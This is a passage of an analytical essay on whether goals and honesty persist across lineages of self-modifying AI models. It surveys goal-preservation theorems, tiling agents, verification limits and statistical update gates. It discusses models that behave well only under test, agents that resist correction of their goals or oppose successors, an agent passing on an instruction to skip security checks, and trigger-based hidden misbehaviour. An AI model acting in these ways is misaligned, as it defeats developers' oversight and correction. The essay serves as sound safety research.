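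A written statement of principles can survive unchanged as long as there are working disks, provided that a program copies the file and no model rewrites it. The document-editing results show how much depends on that condition. The interpretation must also be preserved, since it can drift even when the text stays the same. A fixed set of difficult cases with agreed answers would help, though it could not cover situations that nobody had imagined.

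Selection can preserve a trait for a very long time, even with a fairly poor test, because the test acts in every round. Suppose a company produces many candidate models each round, 1% of the successors of honest models are dishonest, and dishonest models never have honest successors. Without selection, only 37% of the candidates would be honest after a hundred rounds. If a test removes half of the dishonest candidates each round, the dishonest share of the survivors settles at about 1%. It would fall to about that level within ten rounds even if half of the candidates were dishonest at the start.

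The test has to last, along with a supply of honest candidates to choose from. The calculation also assumes that every dishonest model is equally likely to fail the test. If some dishonest models can recognise the test and behave well during it, selection removes the others while these multiply, and the trait that lasts is good behaviour under test conditions.

*Instrumental goals*, such as having more computing power or avoiding shutdown, are means to many other ends. They don't need to pass from one model to the next, because a capable model with almost any long-term aim could work out that computing power would help, just as people with very different ambitions all find money useful. These goals would persist as long as models plan ahead and such resources are useful in their environment. They may therefore outlast anything that designers put in deliberately. Designers who want to prevent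 them would have to change those conditions, since removing the goals from the first model would not stop a later one from rediscovering them.

Learned values, which exist only as patterns in a model's weights, are the least likely to survive if each round trains a new model from examples. The successor must infer them from a limited sample. If values are lost the way sentence constructions are in iterated learning, those that matter only in unusual situations will disappear first. A model may produce a million examples of polite, accurate answers but none showing what to do when it discovers that it could alter its own honesty test. Successors made by fine-tuning also inherit weights, which should help, though even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

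Jenner and colleagues discuss a more hopeful possibility from Wentworth's wider research programme. Many different learners may arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. If human values are among them, each model could learn them from its data and would not need to inherit them from the first model. However, the evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features is mixed. A lineage could also keep the concept of honesty but lose the motive to be honest, because a model needs a good concept of honesty to deceive people well.

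A learned value would last only if some part of the process restored it whenever it weakened. That part might be training data that no model can alter, a test that reliably detects the loss, or a model that deliberately protects its values when it builds a successor.

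## Whether an agent would keep its own goals, and could prove it

An AI agent that builds its own successor might deliberately give it the same goals, because a successor with different goals would use its abilities to pursue those instead. If agents did this reliably, designers would only have to give the first agent the right goals, and each agent would pass them on to the next.

### The argument that agents protect their goals

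Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. His argument describes goals by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. It has four premises:

1. The agent has a stable utility function, and this function concerns what happens in the world.
2. The agent chooses every action, including changes to itself, by how much utility it expects from the results according to its present function.
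3. It can foresee how a change to its utility function would alter its later actions.
4. A successor with a different function would achieve less of what the present one values.

Such an agent will reject changes to its utility function. Words like "reject" and "want" describe which actions a system selects and need not imply feelings. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would then work against everything it had valued, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

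The argument applies to each successor, so the goal would be an invariant of the lineage. It would not be an attractor, because nothing in the argument restores a lost goal. If a mistake in the fortieth round replaced the love of books with a love of bookshelves, the next model would judge further changes by their effect on bookshelves and protect that goal just as firmly. Goal preservation therefore has to work in every round.

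### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, every action has two parts. One is something the agent does in the world, and the other is its choice of the policy, or rule for selecting actions, that it will follow from the next step on. It can choose any policy that has a name, such as any computer program. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility that is k steps away by g^k, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. The value of doing a and handing over to policy π′ is then

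Q(a, π′) = E[u + g × V(π′)]

Here u is the utility from this step, V(π′) is the discounted utility of everything that would happen under π′, and E is the average over what the agent believes might happen. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that fill in this formula differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
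| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose an agent gets its utility from winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, because its later self will be perfectly satisfied. The realistic agent does not use it, because its present utility function values winning and its later self would no longer try to win.

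Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy that later replaces it will also act optimally by the first utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. An optimal policy would not install a successor that would choose a worse action in some situation that could arise next, because installing it would lower the expected utility of the present action. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal agent leaves itself unchanged. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers all optimal realistic agents, however they decide between equally good actions.

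Two of the three agents fail, so the theorem doesn't show that self-modification is safe in general. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic type with agents built to maximise the utility of each moment, as in reinforcement learning. The ignorant type arises when designers treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, a standard simplification.

Even when the theorem applies, preserving the agent's goals may be undesirable. A realistic agent protects its first utility function whether or not the designers got it right, so it will resist their attempts to correct a mistake. If it is supposed to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. Suppose training gave the first model in the lineage of a thousand models the goal of appearing honest to its graders. Perfect goal preservation would then keep the thousandth model working to appear honest, when the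 company wanted it to be honest.

### Whether real systems meet the premises

Omohundro himself lists three exceptions. An agent might value something about its own stored utility function, such as how long it contains the value zero, and could then get what it values only by rewriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent in a conflict might adopt a real desire for revenge, even if revenge would badly harm the agent itself, and show this desire to its opponents to deter them.

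Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases in which an agent gives up part of its goal under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones to avoid destruction. Omohundro considers such situations rare and artificial. But they may be common for commercial AI models, because a developer can retrain or retire a model at any time. A model that understood this might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid a larger one.

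AI systems also may not have stable utility functions to begin with. Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money travelling in circles without getting anywhere better. A system that can examine itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, until it behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function.

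But removing an inconsistency means changing a preference. The traveller can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each choice makes a different city the favourite. The goal-preservation argument can't determine which preference to reverse, because it applies only to an agent whose preferences are already consistent. A lineage could therefore change its goals a great deal before they become stable.

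*If Anyone Builds It* describes how an AI would use its present preferences to revise its preferences, much as people do when they try to become more patient. If training had given it an impulse of curiosity that it did not value for its own sake, it might replace the impulse with an explicit calculation of what new information is worth. Once its preferences had settled, it would endorse even a strange goal, such as baking cheesecakes 300 metres tall, because pursuing that goal is a good way to get such cakes. On this account, goal preservation makes the settled preferences last but does little to connect them to what the designers put in.

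The first model may not have the designers' goal either. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment on goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one during training. The system got rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which showed that it had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

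Present systems also seem to fall short of the third premise. An agent can reject a change to its goals only if it recognises the change and has some control over it. The Hyperagents program wrote its own edits and passed on to its successors an instruction to skip security checks, but there was no sign that it had considered how this would affect their behaviour on other tasks. In a coding agent whose refusals were weakened by its memory, a fixed procedure updated that memory, so the agent never had to decide whether to accept the changes.

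### Whether an agent would want to build a better successor

An agent that cares about keeping its goals may prefer not to build a successor if it can't be sure the successor would share them. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI systems would therefore have good reason to avoid improving themselves. People fear highly capable AI because it might have different goals and compete with them for resources, and Salib argues that an AI should fear its own improved successor for the same reasons.

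It might seem that an AI could simply copy its goal into the successor. Salib considers several versions, using an AI that makes paper clips:

- *A new system with a copy of the training objective.* If the objective rewards each system only for the clips that it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor.
- *A system trained on exactly the same objective, sharing one score.* Both systems may misgeneralise. The first may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the second finds that casting them is more efficient and learns to value casting. By the objective this is progress, but for the first AI it is a failure.
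- *Exact copies of the first AI.* The copies have the same goal, but if that goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", they too are rivals. Large groups of copies may also behave in ways that none of them intends.
- *Faster hardware for the same AI.* This carries the least risk, but it may require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and a much faster mind might still develop new priorities.

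An AI can read its training objective but not the goals it learned, which are spread across billions of weights. Researchers have the same problem when they try to align AI with human goals.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Recognising the risk looks easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it could align its successors. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at that level, at least if the AIs can influence it. They might also cooperate to prevent an arms race among themselves, for instance by showing one another their code.

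So far, AI systems have had little say, because people give the instructions and decide when to train the next model. Models that help with AI research may lack the kind of goals Salib describes, may not see a successor as a threat, or may follow instructions anyway. Salib's argument explicitly excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals.

The argument also overstates how much the risk of a changed goal would deter an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose that each round of improvement would raise an agent's final output of paper clips by 10%, but with a 5% chance that the successor gets a different goal and makes none. One round multiplies the expected output by 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, so the agent goes ahead, and each successor that still has the goal makes the same calculation. After 20 rounds the expected output is 2.4 times the original, but the chance that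 the goal has survived is only 36%. Every agent in this lineage acted sensibly by its own standards and satisfied all of Omohundro's premises except the last, which held for any successor whose goal had changed but not for the gamble as a whole. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because their agent always knows exactly which policy it is installing.

If Salib is right, lineages in which agents choose for themselves whether to create successors should preserve goals fairly well, because each agent would wait until it could align its successor. Those goals could still be ones no human wanted.

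### What happens if the agent makes slightly imperfect choices

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best action, which is impossible in any complicated environment. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) proved that an almost perfect agent need not preserve its goals almost perfectly. Their result is the main objection to relying on goal preservation.

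They consider an agent whose first choice, which includes its choice of successor, falls short of the best possible expected value by at most e. Value again means the discounted sum of utility over all future steps. Since utility is at most 1 per step, the total can never exceed 1 + g + g² + ..., which is 1/(1 − g). Tětek and colleagues show that by step t the agent may have changed into one that loses as much as

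min(e / g^(t−1), 1/(1 − g))

of the value still attainable from that step on. The agent can modify itself at every step, so each step may also be a round.

To prove this, let D be the expected loss measured from step t. At the first step, the initial agent discounts this loss to g^(t−1) × D. Its total shortfall is at most e, so g^(t−1) × D is at most e, and D is at most e / g^(t−1). The second term in the formula caps the loss at the most any agent can lose.

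Take e = 0.001 and g = 0.99, so that the most an agent can lose is 100.

| Step | Largest possible loss of future value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 1,147 and later | 100 |

An agent whose first choice is within 0.001% of the maximum can thus have a successor that loses everything about 1,150 steps later. Making e ten times smaller delays this by only about 230 steps.

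Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes very close to this bound. The agent chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. With the numbers above, it and its successors choose the good action 1,146 times in a row and the bad one forever afterwards. Its designers would see flawless behaviour until the switch. The agent accepts this plan because the total loss, valued from the first step, is slightly less than 0.001.

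Solving the bound for the step T at which the loss can become total gives

T = 1 + (1 / ln(1/g)) × ln( [1/(1 − g)] / e )

Apart from the added 1, this result has the same form as the formula for the predictability horizon in weather forecasting, though Tětek and colleagues do not make that comparison. The maximum loss corresponds to the tolerance, e to the initial error, and ln(1/g) to the Lyapunov exponent. This shared form is why greater precision at the start helps so little.

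The two cases are alike only mathematically. Errors in the atmosphere grow this way on most days because of how air moves. Here the bound grows because the agent gives little weight to the distant future, which designers may be able to change. With g = 0.999, the loss could become total only after about 13,800 steps, twelve times as long. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. The result shows that a small first error doesn't rule out decline, but it doesn't imply that every slightly imperfect agent will get worse, let alone at this speed. The model also leaves out any outside correction.

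How much a self-modifying agent can lose depends on what one assumes about its successors. An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose choices are within e of the best in every situation, never loses more than e. For an agent that can modify itself, the theorem assumes this accuracy only of the first agent, and its successors may be much less accurate. If every successor were also within e of the best, the loss would still be at most e, but something would have to enforce this in each round.

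Other kinds of error do not grow with time, provided that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues calculated bounds for these too:

- If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.001 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 100 (again with g = 0.99), however often it modifies itself.
- If its beliefs about what will happen next are wrong by at most 0.001 in probability, it can lose about 18 out of 100, because small errors in prediction add up over a long future.
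- If it uses a discount factor of 0.99 when the right one is 0.999, it can lose about 867 out of a possible 1,000. Such an agent would give up everything after the 69th step in return for the first 69.

These losses stay constant because each successor works from the same slightly wrong picture and optimises as perfectly as the last. A small error in the goal can therefore stay small over any number of rounds, but an equally small error in choosing actions may grow. So an agent's skill at judging successors matters to designers at least as much as getting its goal exactly right. But a constant loss can still be large, as the impatient agent shows.

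### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent that proved each change safe before making it would not have to rely on nearly perfect judgment. People usually seek proofs because even tiny independent risks add up over a billion changes. Proofs that rest on the same axioms do not fail independently, so if the axioms are true and the proof checker works, all billion proofs are sound.

Everitt and colleagues mention the best-known design of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such a proof is difficult when the successor is more capable than the machine itself, because an agent that could predict its successor's every move would have no need to build it. *Vingean reflection*, an explanatory article, compares the agent's position to that of the programmers of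 the chess computer Deep Blue. They could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and so had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection is abstract reasoning of this sort about a mind whose exact choices one can't predict. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how to make an agent's reasoning about its own future versions reliable.

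Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it can approve a successor that works by the same principles, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, obstructs this approval, and they called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose that the first model accepts an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs from T. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must prove the following from T for each action:

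If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Anyone who trusts T would agree with this. But Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, states that T can prove "if T proves C, then C" only for those statements C that T already proves. One can derive it from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves C, then C".
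2. Add the assumption "C is false" to T. The enlarged set now proves that T does not prove C.
3. This amounts to proving that the enlarged set is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "C is false" would be a proof of C from T.
4. By Gödel's result, a set of axioms that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T together with "C is false" leads to a contradiction, which means that T already proves C.

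The first model can therefore approve the successor's actions only if it has already proved each one safe itself. In the chess example, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to check every move in advance.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let T1 consist of T0 plus the statement that everything T0 proves is true, and let each later theory extend the one before it in the same way. A model that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, and a model that uses T2 can approve one that uses T1. A lineage of a thousand models could start with T999 and end with T0. This is unsatisfactory for an endless lineage, because the sequence eventually reaches T0 and no model can approve a successor with axioms as strong as its own. The obstacle is less of a problem for a fixed number of rounds, which is usually all that designers need a guarantee for. The larger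 practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network.

Another way is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent only needs to think its successor's conclusions are very likely to be right. Armstrong did not show that these agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its present circumstances.

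Probabilities bring back the problem that proofs were meant to solve, since 99.9% trust in each successor is not enough for a thousand rounds if the errors are independent. Much therefore depends on how errors combine. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* give a model in which an agent's error about its own future choices is added to the final result without growing. This is more encouraging than the exponential bound of Tětek and colleagues, but according to the notes, the error is a permanent obstacle to tiling unless it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns.

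*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists error-tolerant design as a separate research problem from highly reliable design, so the plan never relied on proof alone. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows why both kinds of design are needed, since an agent that reliably keeps its goal will also keep a wrong one.

### What no checker can decide for every program

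Another objection from logic is that checking may be impossible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can use a system's current safety certification to determine whether the system will still be safe after its next self-modification.

The result builds on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. This limit extends to self-modification. Let C be any computation, and suppose that an honest model is about to install a successor that runs C for n steps before answering its n-th question. The successor answers honestly if C is still running and dishonestly if C has finished, so it is honest forever only if C never finishes.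 A checker that could judge all such updates could therefore determine for every computation whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Gumbau Mezquita considers several ways out and argues that each fails. Real computers are finite, so one could in principle check every state a particular machine can reach. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to restrict AI to finite designs that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this makes a single fixed system decidable, though the check may take far too long. However, Gumbau Mezquita argues that it gives no guarantee covering every configuration the system might change into. A second AI could supervise the first, but an equally general supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

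Practical tests with limited time and questions are no better in this analysis. For any such test that does not reject correct evidence, some sequence of modifications passes at every stage while violating the property throughout. For example, a lineage could be honest only on a fixed list of test questions. This shows that such sequences exist, but not that they are likely. The argument that small model errors ruin climate forecasts had the same weakness.

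Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can receive lasting certification, and that such systems are no longer general. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but designers need only a checker that never approves an unsafe change, even if it rejects many safe ones. Similarly, programmers can prove that a loop that counts to ten stops, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

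In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs that inspect and modify themselves should have to supply a proof with every modification. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. Finding a proof may be very hard, but the system that proposes the change has to do that work. A small, fixed program can check the finished proof, because checking is mechanical and always ends. The checker does not have to be as intelligent as the system it checks, so there is no need for an endless chain of supervisors.

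The drawback is that the system must give up every improvement it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the workable methods of containment, and says they all sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the remaining dispute is over how much a system could still improve under such a rule. Ordinary software may still improve a good deal. For a language model that changes billions of weights in each round, a rule requiring proof of honesty would currently reject almost every update.

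A proof also covers only what someone has formalised. Developers might prove that no model in a lineage can write to the honesty test, but a model could still change the program that reads the test. Similarly, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that the realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but the agent might still rewrite the chess program to report wins that never happened. Most proofs also leave out hardware faults and stolen passwords. To prove that a thousand models will be honest, someone would first have to define mathematically what it means to mislead a person, and the proof would preserve any mistake in that definition through all thousand rounds.

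## Checking and correcting along the way

Whatever designers prove or build in before the first round has to hold for everything that happens later. Weather forecasters don't rely on their starting point in this way, because they correct it several times a day. They call the method data assimilation, and ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes the cycle:

1. Run a short forecast from the latest estimate of the atmosphere's state.
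2. Compare the forecast with new observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and ships.
3. Adjust the forecast's starting state, within the laws of physics, until the forecast fits the observations closely, allowing for errors in both.
4. Start the next forecast from the result.

The Met Office (2025) does this every six hours for the whole globe and every hour for the United Kingdom. At ECMWF the calculation takes about an hour, and the newest observations are about two hours old when the estimate is ready.

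For a single quantity, such as the temperature in one place, the adjustment is

new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = F / (F + R)

F and R are the error variances of the forecast and the observation, so the less accurate the forecast, the more weight the observation gets. If errors grow by a factor G between observations, the variance of the new estimate settles at R(1 − 1/G²) after many cycles. For example, if errors double in a day and observations arrive every six hours, the typical error settles at about 54% of the typical error in a single observation. A bad first estimate makes almost no difference after a few days. This calculation assumes a perfect model, but it shows how forecasts can stay good for decades without a perfect start.

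Data assimilation doesn't remove the two-week limit, since each forecast still gets less accurate the further it extends past the latest observations. It also corrects only the forecasters' estimate of the atmosphere, not the weather itself. Developers of a self-modifying lineage also need to correct the model itself if they find that it has become dishonest.

### Predicting and steering

In an article for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) uses pinball to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at least L = 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives slightly off course, it strikes the curved edge at a different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error in its position has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R = 5. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, therefore grows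 to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path between the disks for more than 12 bounces.

Some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. Heninger says this is because professionals avoid the disks. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Critics reply that this concedes the main point, because a player who regularly regains control of the ball has to predict its path only until the next shot. If a machine could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and correct its course after every bounce, the ball would reach each disk about half a millimetre off target, however long the game lasted. The limit of 12 bounces applies when the player does not intervene after launching the ball.

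Sensitive dependence can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push has a large effect later. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) demonstrated this with the three equations that Lorenz studied in 1963. The equations' trajectories circle in one wing of a butterfly-shaped attractor and switch to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep a simulated trajectory in one wing, using only imperfect measurements of it. After each measurement, their program ran three forecasts from slightly different states. If any forecast switched wings, the program nudged the trajectory based on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not.

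Nudges of about 3% of the measurement error worked well in runs of 8,000 steps, or roughly a hundred orbits, but random nudges did not. A switch takes about 2.3 orbits to develop, and control rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered less than about 2.5 orbits. Steering therefore still requires prediction, but only far enough ahead to act in time.

The same reasoning applies to a lineage in which each model passes on 1.01 times its deviation from the intended share of misleading answers, plus a random change of about 0.1 percentage points. Without correction, the deviation grows without limit. Developers could instead test each model and retrain it to remove half of the measured deviation before it builds its successor. If the test is accurate to 0.2 points, which takes about 5,000 questions, the typical deviation settles at about 0.16 points and stays there however many rounds follow.

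A constant flaw in the test does not average out in this way. If the test misses one percentage point of misleading answers, the lineage settles about one point above the intended share. The method also works only if changes happen slowly enough for a test to catch them. The simulated customer-service agent that collapsed between its fiftieth and sixtieth rounds would have needed more frequent tests.

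### Copies and majority votes

Computers can preserve some things without any steering, because they can copy them exactly. A single bit that flips with probability 0.01 per round keeps almost no information about its original value after a few hundred rounds. Suppose instead that a computer keeps three copies of the bit and, after every round, resets all three to the majority value. The result is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same round, which has the probability

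3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

| Copies | Chance of failure per round | Correlation with the original after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0000099 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.00000034 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Each additional pair of copies reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 30. How often the computer votes matters as much as the number of copies. If three copies go uncorrected for 100 rounds and the computer votes only once, at the end, the answer is right only 60% of the time, compared with 97% when it votes after every round.

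The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If one flip in ten comes from a fault that affects every copy at once, such as a power surge, the failure rate cannot fall below 0.001 per round, and the correlation after 100 rounds cannot exceed 0.82, even with a thousand copies. The method also needs discrete values. A computer can reset a damaged bit because only 0 and 1 are valid, but a model's honesty has no such set of valid values. Developers can restore the exact weights of an earlier model, but they then lose the improvements from later rounds.

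### Goals that could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that error correction could help keep goals stable for extremely long periods. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They expect that people could then, with enough investment, build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They argue that this is feasible and mostly leave aside whether it is likely. They also warn that locking in badly chosen values could be an existential risk.

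Storage is the easier part. A written constitution leaves many cases open, so an institution could instead store a complete AI mind that had discussed difficult cases at length with the founders. It could keep copies in many places and replace any that were damaged. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part several times and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

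But error correction only ensures that a program runs as written. An AI that learns about the world changes even when every calculation is correct, and its values may change too if they are not cleanly separated from its other knowledge. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift might be very rare, but don't rely on this. Their institution would often reset its AI systems to a well-tested state. Supervisors with less experience would block any catastrophic action by systems that need long experience to do their work. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds would vote on important decisions, which would remove random drift.

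A stored goal still needs interpretation when the world changes. Suppose that the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and that centuries later people ask whether a million copies of one digital mind should have a million votes. The institution could start up the original AI judge and ask it. The judge would first have to learn what had happened since its creation, and this learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs that it has:

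- The judge's conclusion plainly contradicts the original values.
- A less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the conclusion, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- Copies reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

If the copies still cannot agree, a sufficiently cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its systems from considering the question again. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that few new questions arise.

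The case is convincing for an institution that changes little, but less so for a self-modifying lineage. Voting offers little protection if all the copies draw the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence. Tests are also most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, and an institution can guarantee this by never improving its AI. For institutions that do want to improve their AI, Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and using many testers at once. That might work for one step, but after a thousand steps the first model could no longer usefully test the last.

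There are also some failures that no behavioural test could detect. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of a certain very large number. The model could check the factors instantly, but the testers could not calculate them, so they could not create the situation in a test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever an unprecedented input of this kind appears, or inspecting its internal computations for such a plan.

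### Risk allowances that add up to a finite total

In a lineage that keeps improving, someone must decide whether to accept each proposed change, and every decision carries some risk. A constant risk per round makes failure certain in the long run. The developers can avoid this by choosing a total risk d at the start and allowing the k-th decision a risk of only

d / (k(k + 1))

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms in the sum cancel, and the first K allowances add up to d(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is always less than d. The chance of at least one wrong decision is no greater than this total, even if the errors are related. If d is 5%, the first decision may carry a risk of 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045% and the thousandth about 0.000005%.

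If the developers know the number of rounds in advance, they can divide the total allowed risk of error equally. With 1,000 decisions and a total of 5%, each decision gets 0.005%, which is much more than the later ones would get otherwise. Either way, the developers need a way to make decisions whose actual risk of error is that low.

### Statistical tests for accepting updates

Many self-improving agents keep a change if it raises their score on a small test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tried this rule, with a 40-problem test, on small language models that edited their own instructions. The models chose their answers partly at random, so scores often rose by luck. In runs where no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on separate problems. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

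PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. The old and new versions answer the same problems, and the test counts only the problems that exactly one version gets right. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version for each counted problem, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however often one checks the result, so PACE can stop and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins.

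In a trial with one large improvement hidden among poor suggestions, PACE accepted only that improvement. But such a test can miss real gains. If each bet is half the stake, a version that wins 70% of the counted problems needs about 40 such problems to pass, and the stake usually shrinks for a version that wins 60%.

The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so PACE may still accept as many as 50 out of a thousand useless changes. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the risk across the whole sequence of changes. Their system is based on Schmidhuber's design, but it requires statistical evidence of each improvement instead of a proof. It uses betting tests and gives each attempt a share of the total risk, which is used up even if the attempt fails. With a total risk of 5%, the stake has to reach 40 at the first attempt and 2,200 at the tenth.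 If the assumptions hold, the chance of ever accepting a change that does not improve the score is at most 5%.

The researchers simulated 2,000 lineages that adjusted the settings of a numerical program over 40 rounds. When only a short preliminary test decided which changes to accept, 76.5% of the lineages accepted at least one harmful change. None did with the Statistical Gödel Machine, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. The same betting test with a constant limit of 5% per change also made no errors here. In a second set of simulations, however, the shrinking allowances reduced the share of lineages with any false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all of the false acceptances prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the lineages also accepted fewer useful changes.

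Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image-recognition model, but made only two attempts. The first change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and passed. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the researchers kept the earlier model.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that a self-modifying lineage could easily violate. Developers must finalize each candidate before drawing the questions used to test it. If the models keep adapting to the same few questions, a higher score may mean only that they have learned the test. *PACE* reuses its 40 problems, and ZayxShawn presents the effect on the whole run as an experimental finding, not as part of the guarantee. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes the more general point that a gain on test data is enough only if the range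 of versions an agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data.

The score must also measure what matters and keep the same meaning throughout. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. A change could raise average honesty and still make a model lie in the one situation where a lie would do the most damage.

### Whether a strict gate stops progress

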